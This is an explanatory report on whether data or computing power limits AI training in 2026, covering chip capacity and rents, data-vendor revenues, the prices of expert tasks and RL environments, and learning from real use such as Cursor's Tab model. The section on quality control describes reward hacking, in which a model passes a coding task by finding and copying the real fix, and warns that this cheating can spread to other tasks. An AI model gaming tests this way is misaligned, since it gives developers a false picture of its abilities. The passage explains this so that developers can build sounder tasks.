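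Even formal proofs need some human checking. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. The 1,147-page written proof had not been released (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). Experts still have to decide whether the formal statement means what physicists take it to mean.

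The claim is false for other tasks, such as those that involve showing that nothing is missing. A reviewer needs only a minute to look up a case that a legal memo cites, but has to repeat the search to check that no other case matters. A security review that reports no flaws is also hard to check, because no short demonstration can prove their absence the way one working attack proves that a flaw exists.

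Checking is also hard when a mistake made during the work isn't visible in the result. A reader of GPT-6 Astra's pilot study could find the reported failures plausible, and would have to examine the settings and the individual runs to discover that the token limit had caused them.

Correcting a model's draft can take more effort than writing one. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that he had already written. He gave the model about forty comments over two rounds. It fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho concluded that he would be better off rewriting the article from scratch. He also argues that models will improve more slowly at writing than at coding, partly because developers find it hard to measure whether one version of a text is better than another.

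Research proposals are perhaps the clearest exception, because a model can write a plausible one in minutes, but the only real test may take months of work. Generating proposals faster therefore worsens the shortage of judgement. The researchers in *TASTE* had six minutes per proposal. At that rate, a thousand proposals would take 100 hours of expert time. Before any discussion, a second expert would agree with the resulting preferences only 53 per cent of the time.

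## What data-centre growth and chip prices show about the shortage of computing power

Ensembles, rewritten text, rollouts and model judges all use computing power to make up for missing data or feedback, so a developer who is short of data may want more chips. The price of renting chips rose steeply for most of 2026, even though companies were adding chips faster than ever. This is evidence against those versions of the claim that data now limits AI training which imply that computing power has become plentiful. Rental prices began to fall in November.

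### How researchers measure capacity

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

The other common unit is the gigawatt, a billion watts of electrical power. A 1-gigawatt site draws about as much power as a million American homes. Some figures cover only the chips, while others cover all the computing equipment or the whole building, which typically needs 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment.

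Researchers estimate the world's total computing power by estimating how many chips of each type makers sell each quarter, then converting them to H100 equivalents (H100e). This counts some chips still in transit or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

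Satellite images provide a separate estimate for individual sites. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes measuring the chillers and cooling towers in the images, inferring the site's power from them, and checking the result against permits and company statements. By September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

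### How fast capacity is growing

Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That average includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the newest figure for total capacity, 2.6-fold growth in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would become about 50 million by the end of 2026.

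In January 2026, AI chips alone would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. By July, AI computing as a whole drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest single site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's 2025 forecast was that it would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026, compared with 100,000 for the leading site in mid-2024. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Capacity has grown faster than power because chips now do more work per watt.

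*AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), a report from the research firm BloombergNEF, puts capital spending by the 14 largest listed data-centre operators at close to $750 billion in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, the operators could build about 17 gigawatts if they spent the whole $750 billion on AI sites. Spending on this scale shows that operators expect demand for chips, but that demand could come from serving customers rather than from training.

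### Who uses the chips, and for what

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It uses companies' statements about their power capacity where these exist, and otherwise financial filings, analysts' estimates and data about individual sites.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent interval |
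|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that were probably running. Much of the rest goes to systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, to smaller developers, and to models for images, biology or robotics.

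Developers use chips for research experiments, for the final training runs that produce their models, and for inference (running finished models for customers). In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of that year's total.

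Training is therefore further from exhausting the text supply than the size of the data centres suggests. In the projection described earlier, the run that uses up the world's usable text takes about 5 × 10^28 operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a site with 1.4 million H100e would take 17 months to finish the run, and a quarter of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would take more than four years.

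Developers can also be short of chips to serve customers while a shortage of data limits their training. In April 2026 Anthropic's paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that subscriptions make this worse because someone who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. Anthropic later agreed to rent all of SpaceX's older site, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

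But AI companies also want chips for R&D, not only to serve customers. OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold during 2025. Even if R&D had used all of its capacity at the end of 2024, half of the capacity a year later would be more than twice as much. OpenAI evidently still had uses for chips in R&D. Some of those chips may have been used to work around a shortage of data, since R&D includes generating rollouts and synthetic text.

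### What happened to rents in 2026

The price of an hour of a chip's time varies. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the market by length of contract. Rentals on demand or for less than three months are often leftover capacity. Providers seldom change the fixed prices they set for these rentals, so the share of chips in use is a better guide to demand than price. Smaller developers and other companies mostly sign contracts of one to three years. The leading laboratories dominate contracts of four or five years, often for 50 megawatts or more at a time. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for its price index and also helps to arrange rentals, so it is well informed but has a commercial interest in the market.

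Most reported hourly rental rates come from Ornn, a trading platform whose index tracks actual rental deals. The investor Tunguz reported its spring figures, and Jeong (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported its September figures. Other reports use sellers' asking prices. 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reported a price increase at the cloud company Nebius, and *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reported a price cut at SpaceX. The H200 is an improved H100, and the B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell.

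| Publisher or seller | Kind of price | Chip | Dollars per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | One-year contracts | H100 | 1.70 in October 2025, 2.35 in March 2026 |
| Ornn | Hourly rentals | H100 | 2.69 in early August, 3.28 on 7 September |
| Ornn | Hourly rentals | B200 | 2.31 in early March, 4.95 in late April, 6.75 on 7 September |
| Nebius | On-demand list price | B200 | 7.15, then 8.50 from 1 October |
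| SpaceX | Asking price for small clusters | Blackwell | About 15, then 10 to 12 in November |

The B200's hourly rate nearly tripled in six months. Tunguz's figure for the price gap between the B200 and the older generation implies that an H200 cost about $2.03 an hour in early March. By September it cost $4.56. Contract prices also rose. Tuhin Srivastava, chief executive of the AI infrastructure company Baseten, said the rate for B200s went from $2.63 to $5.10 when a contract came up for renewal.

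Advertised prices can be well above what customers pay. In mid-October, one index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an early transaction price with a later advertised price would therefore exaggerate the rise.

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. According to its figures, as relayed by 财联社, multi-year rates for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Ornn's on-demand rate for the B200 fell by only 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, adds that the B300 had fallen 24 per cent since mid-October and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about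 50,000 H200s. Brokers described start-ups quietly trying to offload capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

The large fall in multi-year rates, alongside a small fall in hourly ones, suggests that customers expect chips to be easier to get later, more than that they have too many now. A customer who signs for five years has to consider what the chip will be worth once newer ones are on sale, and JPMorgan expected makers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. The unsold servers do point to some surplus already, at least among smaller customers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed its price cut but said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive. His claim is weak evidence because he is a seller, but it could be true, since the two markets can move separately.

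A similar fall in prices in 2024 was a poor guide to how much computing power frontier developers needed. *11th October 2024* (Willison, 2024) quoted an analysis by Eugene Cheah, founder of the hosting company Featherless, which found that H100 rents had dropped from $8 an hour to $2. Companies were reselling capacity they had reserved, and fewer new companies were training large models from scratch. OpenAI nevertheless quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025. In November 2026 Cheah again reported lower prices, having signed leases of three to five years at 20 per cent below October's average.

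### What a rent can and cannot prove about data

The high rent for chips in the summer of 2026 shows that some customers gained at least that much from another hour of a chip's time, so compute was not plentiful. It does not show whether those customers were training models or serving users, or whether the same money would have done more for training if spent on data.

High chip rents can make data the bottleneck. In the earlier example, a developer with ten million dollars could get its model to pass three more tasks by buying compute, or two more by buying data. If demand from other companies' customers triples the rent, the same money buys a third as many chip-hours and might add only one task. Data is then the better purchase, even though chips have become scarcer. Something like this may have happened in early 2026, since SemiAnalysis attributed much of the rise in rents to AI agents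 and to image and video generation, which mainly use chips for inference.

A fall in rents has the opposite effect on that developer, because a dollar buys more compute. 财联社 attributes November's fall partly to new American export rules, which left more chips available in the United States. Parekh explains that the rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres. 财联社 also says that higher financing costs and delays in building data centres reduced demand. A data shortage could lower rents too, if developers stopped renting chips because they had nothing useful to train on, but 财联社 does not give that as a cause.

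### Power, chips and finance

The main argument that compute is still the tighter limit is that building more is hard. Sites in Epoch AI's 2025 database take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt. Besides land, a developer needs permits, a large power connection and completed grid work. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is getting 1.43 gigawatts from five sites with different developers, who can build at the same time.

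In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported shortages of memory and of TSMC's most advanced wafers, with contract prices for two common types of memory heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned projects. Higher supply costs therefore caused part of the rise in rents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply on 18 November, shortly before the reports of unsold servers.

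Whether money is a limit is more disputed. An article from The Information about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck. Those companies borrow heavily to build, so the cost of capital affects them sooner than most. In August Epoch AI reached the opposite conclusion after finding nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company had announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google chips alone, but the chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of that. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest. The unprotected part, whose lenders are also the last to recover their money, pays 8.5 per cent. Epoch had already projected in June that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies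 would overtake their operating cash flow by the end of the third quarter. Financing costs were rising in November, which makes Epoch's August conclusion look less secure.

These limits will matter more if the leading developers keep growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI considers a case in which two developers have 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Longer training runs can make up the difference only for a while. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and it expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

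Slower growth in compute would also postpone a shortage of text. If compute for the largest training run grew only 2.5-fold a year, as new chip capacity does now, the stock of text in the earlier example would last 4.4 years instead of 2.5 years.

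## What developers pay for labels, experts and practice tasks

Chip rental prices are public, but developers buy most expert labels and practice tasks through private contracts. Most known prices come from interviews, leaked accounts and sellers' announcements. These sources suggest that a task usually costs less than the computing power a developer uses to train on it, and that sellers struggle to produce enough good tasks.

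### From naming pictures to building workplaces

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train programs to recognise objects. The web had plenty of photographs, but few were reliably labelled. The team downloaded candidates from search engines and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to say whether each one contained a given object. The collection grew to about 14 million photographs. Almost anyone could do this work, so the labels were cheap to buy in bulk.

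Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers used to compare models, were wrong. A model can learn to recognise dogs even if a few are mislabelled, but errors at that rate make it hard to rank two models whose scores differ by one percentage point.

By 2022 language models could write fluent answers, but developers needed to know which answers people wanted. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's answers. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The contractors agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and many of their labels therefore reflected personal taste.

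As models improved, ordinary raters could no longer tell a good legal or medical answer from a bad one. Developers needed to know how specialists do the work and how to recognise when it is done well, so they turned to professionals. The SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes lawyers, doctors and finance specialists who design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to reward an attempt. Some also grade models' answers. Their contracts typically last at least three months.

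A written solution shows a model one good way to do a task, but the model also needs somewhere to practise, which an RL environment provides. The environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, or a copy of a spreadsheet program, where it has to build a table of revenue by region. Software engineers build the copy, and experts supply the tasks and often the rubrics, so developers who buy environments still need expert labels.

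Even where raw material is abundant, as in coding, usable tasks can be scarce. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that automatically turns public code into tasks. It started with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. It kept those that had a clear description and came with tests, then had a language model work out how to install each program. A task counted as valid only if at least one test failed before the real fix, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, just under 5 per cent of the original pull requests.

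DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, to train its V3.2 model. At the prices below, buying that many would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Private code is harder to get, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their code.

Knowledge of how a particular company works is even harder to collect. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a specific company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. The distinction suits Foody's business, because he runs Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers and now wants to sell its services to the companies that have this knowledge. The distinction is still useful, because an outside accountant can explain how to close a company's books but not which exceptions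 a particular finance department allows.

### Prices for tasks and environments

Barber and Denain give the most detailed account of prices, based on answers they gathered from 18 people for Epoch AI in early 2026. These people worked at start-ups that build environments, at leading AI developers and at newer developers known as "neolabs". The table combines their answers with Kourabi and Patel's figure for website copies.

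| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely up to $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Contract with a developer | $300,000 to $500,000 in some cases, often over $1 million a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

One copy of a website or office program can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost. A $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At the usual price of $20,000 each, 500 copies would cost only about $10 million.

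Exclusive rights cost more partly because the seller gives up other customers. If a task would sell to four or five developers at $400 each, the seller needs $1,600 to $2,000 from a single buyer to earn as much. The buyer also gets training material that its rivals lack. Depue thinks this advantage will become more important, since models have been similar so far partly because developers trained them on much the same internet data.

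Barber and Denain's figures are good evidence of the usual range of prices but much weaker evidence of the average. Their 18 contributors, nine interviewed and nine answering in writing, were anonymous and not a random sample. Sellers benefit if buyers believe that good tasks are expensive and that demand is about to surge, as one founder predicted for office work. However, a researcher at a neolab, which buys tasks, confirmed the range of $200 to $2,000. The multiple for exclusive rights is less certain because it came from two founders, although they gave it independently.

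Sellers also know little about how customers use what they buy. One founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples of good work for fine-tuning. Another said that developers trailing the leaders were more interested in fine-tuning, because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build.

### Why quality control limits supply

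Several contributors said the hardest part of the business was producing more tasks without lowering quality. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Another said this was the only thing holding back the company's revenue. A founder might say so to imply that demand is unlimited, but buyers complained about quality too. A researcher at an AI developer described many useless environments whose builders had let a model write a buggy copy of a website. Depue, who has seen such data first-hand, also says its quality varies massively.

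Contributors' main concern was reward hacking. In one type of coding task, the model has to fix a bug in an old version of a program. If the task's author forgets to delete the later versions, the model can pass the tests by looking up the real fix and copying it. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking.

A task must also be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several contributors wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the developer cannot tell whether the task is hard or impossible unless an expert has solved it without seeing the answer. One contributor would discard a task once the model solved it about 70 per cent of the time. A developer therefore needs new tasks as its model improves, even if the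 old ones were excellent.

Another worry was that contractors might have a language model do the work. The developer would then pay an expert's rate for an answer it could have generated itself, mistakes included. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. The study was small and did not involve professionals, but experts face a similar temptation whenever a model can produce work that passes inspection.

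Working conditions can strengthen that temptation. Contractors who are paid a fixed sum per task and expect no further work earn more per hour by finishing quickly than by spending an afternoon looking for loopholes in a grader. A neolab researcher told Barber and Denain that motivating contractors was a large part of the "grunt work", and that people able to supervise them were hard to find.

### How a bad task wastes more than its price

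Mechanize, a start-up that builds software-engineering environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of computing power training on each task. If so, the compute costs more than the task even at $2,000, the top of the usual range. Let P be the price of a task, C the cost of the compute used to train on it, and g the share of tasks that turn out to be useful. Each useful task then costs

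(P + C)/g

Suppose one vendor charges $200 per task and half of its tasks are useful, while another charges $2,000 and 90 per cent are useful. Before compute, a useful task costs $400 from the first vendor and $2,222 from the second. With $2,400 of compute for every task, useful or not, the costs are $5,200 and $4,889, so the second vendor is slightly cheaper. At these prices and this compute cost, the $200 tasks are the better buy only if they are at least 59 per cent as likely to be useful as the $2,000 ones.

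This argument encourages developers to pay for quality, which benefits Mechanize. The result also depends on the estimate that training on a task takes $2,400 of compute. If it took $500, the $200 tasks would need to be only 28 per cent as likely to be useful as the more expensive ones. Developers can test a task with a few dozen attempts and drop it if the model never succeeds, which saves most of the compute that an impossible task would waste.

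Such a test cannot detect a task that rewards cheating, because the successful attempts look like progress. The developer then pays for the task and for the compute used to train the model to cheat. If the cheating carries over to other tasks, it also reduces the value of training on those. The formula leaves out this damage, so it understates how much a developer should pay to avoid bad tasks.

### The companies that sell data

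Depue estimated in July 2026 that AI developers were paying data vendors about $7 billion a year. He does not explain how he got this figure, but the known revenues of the largest vendors make it plausible.

| Vendor | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | More than $1.4 billion |
| Surge AI | Annual rate, January 2026 | About $1 billion |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million |
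| Mercor | Annual rate, June 2026 | $2 billion |

The figures for Scale and Surge come from Kourabi and Patel, who say the Surge figure is their own estimate. The Information obtained Mercor's figures from a financial document, which 茄子 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, and the company expected an annual rate of $2.8 billion by December. If Depue's total is right, Mercor's June rate was more than a quarter of the market.

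About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, warns that its revenue is a gross figure, which matters to investors who want to know what the company keeps. The gross figure is the right measure of what developers pay for data. The share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and Mercor forecast 56 per cent by 2030. That forecast fits the founders' view that organising experts is harder than finding them, but the increase could also come from selling more software, because a vendor can sell the same environment to several customers.

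In July Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Dina notes that Mercor's chief executive had earlier invested in Deeptune. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier.

Data vendors can lose revenue quickly because they depend on a few large customers. In the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue came from companies that develop AI models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in the spring. Scale lost most of its business with leading developers after it came under Meta's control, because they did not want a competitor to see what data they were buying.

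Smaller sellers compete mainly to supply environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with over a dozen of these companies and often becomes a new company's first customer, probably to create enough competition to bring prices down. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data, and has been building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins. Google's models can practise on the company's own office software, and Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use it, though internal politics may slow the company down.

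Chinese developers are also buying. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and credit environments with much of the improvement in two of those companies' models. Osawa reports in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that a Chinese competitor to Surge reached that valuation on only $30 million in orders. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese customers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Investors evidently expect this market to grow, but a high valuation reflects expected sales and is weak evidence of what limits training now.

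### Spending on data and on computing power

Developers spend much more on computing power than on bought data. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI alone expected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, nearly three times Depue's estimate for all data vendors together. TechSpot reports a similar figure, $19.18 billion, for OpenAI's total research and development cost in 2025, but that total also covers costs other than compute, and $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft.

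At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 29 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI attributed to five leading developers. If the other four spent as much on research per chip as OpenAI, the five would spend about $67 billion on research compute in 2026, and the $7 billion paid to vendors would be about a tenth of that. The true share could be much higher or lower, because Google makes its own chips and some of the $7 billion comes from other customers.

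Anthropic's figures are similar. In September 2025 The Information reported that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. $1 billion would be about 24 per cent of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports a total for the first half of 2026 that was almost four times the amount a year earlier. Half of $1 billion is only about 6 per cent of that $8.945 billion, though the total includes the cost of serving customers. If Anthropic spent what it had discussed, its environment spending was therefore probably between 6 and 24 per cent of its spending on research compute.

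The accounts of two Chinese developers put an upper limit on their spending on data. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $86 million on costs other than compute and staff. In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $48 million on such other costs. These other costs presumably include bought data, along with expenses such as rent and marketing. Even if all of that money had gone on data, MiniMax would have spent 1.7 times as much on research compute as on data, and Z.ai 3.8 times as much.

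Payments to vendors are only part of what data costs. Depue's figure excludes work that developers do themselves, and Barber and Denain heard that developers were moving more of it in-house. Vendor revenue also excludes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Developers get some valuable data without paying separately for it, for example when people use their products. Some of the money paid for data goes to compute, since Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

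### Why the larger expense need not be the bottleneck

The bottleneck is the input on which an extra dollar would add the most, and it may not be the largest expense. Suppose every useful task costs $1,000 to buy and takes $2,400 of compute to train on. If a developer has enough compute for 100,000 tasks but only 80,000 good tasks, tasks are the bottleneck, because spending another $1,000 on a task lets it use $2,400 of idle compute. If it has 120,000 good tasks, compute is the bottleneck, because it cannot train on them all. Compute is the larger expense in both cases.

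Real training is more flexible because a developer with spare chips can have the model attempt old tasks more times, though this helps less as the model masters them.

Data can be important even when its price is low. Web text cost developers very little, yet they could not have built language models without it. Competition between dozens of small sellers, some backed by investors, can keep a task's price well below its value to the buyer. The price of exclusive rights suggests this sometimes happens, since a developer that pays five times the shared price must think the task is worth at least that much. But some of that value may come from denying the task to rivals.

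Spending on data could be low because developers need little more of it, or because vendors cannot produce enough of what developers want. The interviews support the second explanation for high-quality tasks, and Mercor's growing revenue shows that demand was rising. However, if good tasks were worth far more to developers than chips, companies with billions to spend would probably have raised their offers until $20,000 tasks became common. Such tasks were still rare in early 2026. Developers may have doubted that a higher price would buy better work, or preferred to spend the money on compute.

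Buying more tasks also increases the need for compute. At $1,000 each, a million tasks would cost $1 billion. Training one model on all of them would cost $2.4 billion in compute at Mechanize's rate, more than half of what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. Developers reuse environments for later models, but training each new model on them requires more compute.

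## Cases of learning from real use, laboratories and robots

Even the best practice task is an expert's guess about what a job requires. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that models should learn mainly by acting in the world and observing what happens. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning.

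"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Human data also cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. The paper adds that a model will outgrow any fixed method of making synthetic data, while the data from a model's own actions improves as the model does. Its main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

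Silver and Sutton also object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. For example, a cook might read a recipe and predict that the cake will be good. Someone who eats the cake also gives human feedback, but bases it on the result. A model trained on predictions like the cook's cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. Similarly, a model trained on expert answers 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newtonian terms, and more answers from the same experts would not have led it to quantum mechanics.

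AlphaProof is a favourable example, because a proof checker responds quickly and almost never makes a mistake. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered games and simulators but did not progress to open-ended problems. They expect "no shortage of grounded signals" once models can act in the world, and list profit, exam results, sleep and carbon dioxide levels among them. Measurements are plentiful, but many would make poor rewards. No single action by a climate-research model would detectably change the global level of carbon dioxide, so the model could not learn from that measurement which of its actions had helped.

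Silver now has a financial interest in the idea. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

### What makes an outcome usable for training

Real-world signals differ in how long they take to arrive, how much they cost, how noisy they are, how much harm a bad attempt can do, and whether anyone can tell what caused the result.

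| Outcome | Delay | Cost of one more result | Main source of noise | Harm from a bad attempt | Finding the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer keeps an edit | Up to an hour | Almost nothing | Haste and personal taste | Usually small, but includes hidden bugs | Easy with a randomised test |
| A designed protein binds | Weeks | A laboratory fee | Measurement error | Low if the protein is harmless | Fairly easy with controls |
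| A drug helps patients | Years | Very high | Differences between patients | Injury or death | Needs a controlled trial |
| A robot picks up a cup | Seconds | Machine time and someone to reset the scene | Small changes in position or lighting | Breakage or injury | Fairly easy |
| A storm follows its forecast path | Days | Almost nothing, since the instruments already exist | Gaps in the measurements | None during training | Unnecessary, since forecasts do not move storms |

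Slow feedback limits how many times a model can improve on its last attempt. A developer that updates a model every five hours can do so about 1,750 times a year. If each update has to wait for a four-week round of laboratory tests, the limit is 13 a year. More money can pay for more tests in each round, but it does much less to shorten the round.

Finding the cause is often the hardest part. If a model starts writing a shop's emails in November and sales rise in December, Christmas may deserve the credit. The shop can find out by sending the model's emails to a random half of its customers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual level of statistical significance, each half needs about

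n = 16 × s²/d²

where s is the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose programmers keep 80 per cent of a model's edits, and a new version raises that share by 2.28 per cent, to 81.8 per cent. Detecting the change takes about 7,700 edits in each group. Now suppose the shop wants to detect a 2 per cent rise in sales per customer, and the standard deviation is five times the average because a few customers buy a great deal. It needs a million customers in each group. Sales are closer to what the shop wants than compliments about its emails, but they are a much weaker training signal.

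### A coding assistant that learns from its users

The best-documented products that learn from use come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

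A simple reward for acceptance would encourage the model to make suggestions constantly, because silence would never earn anything. Cursor instead trained it to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds a threshold, as ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* describes. With a threshold of 25 per cent, for example, an accepted suggestion could earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

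0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before. If they had previously accepted 30 out of every 100, they would now accept 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. The model had mostly learned when to keep quiet.

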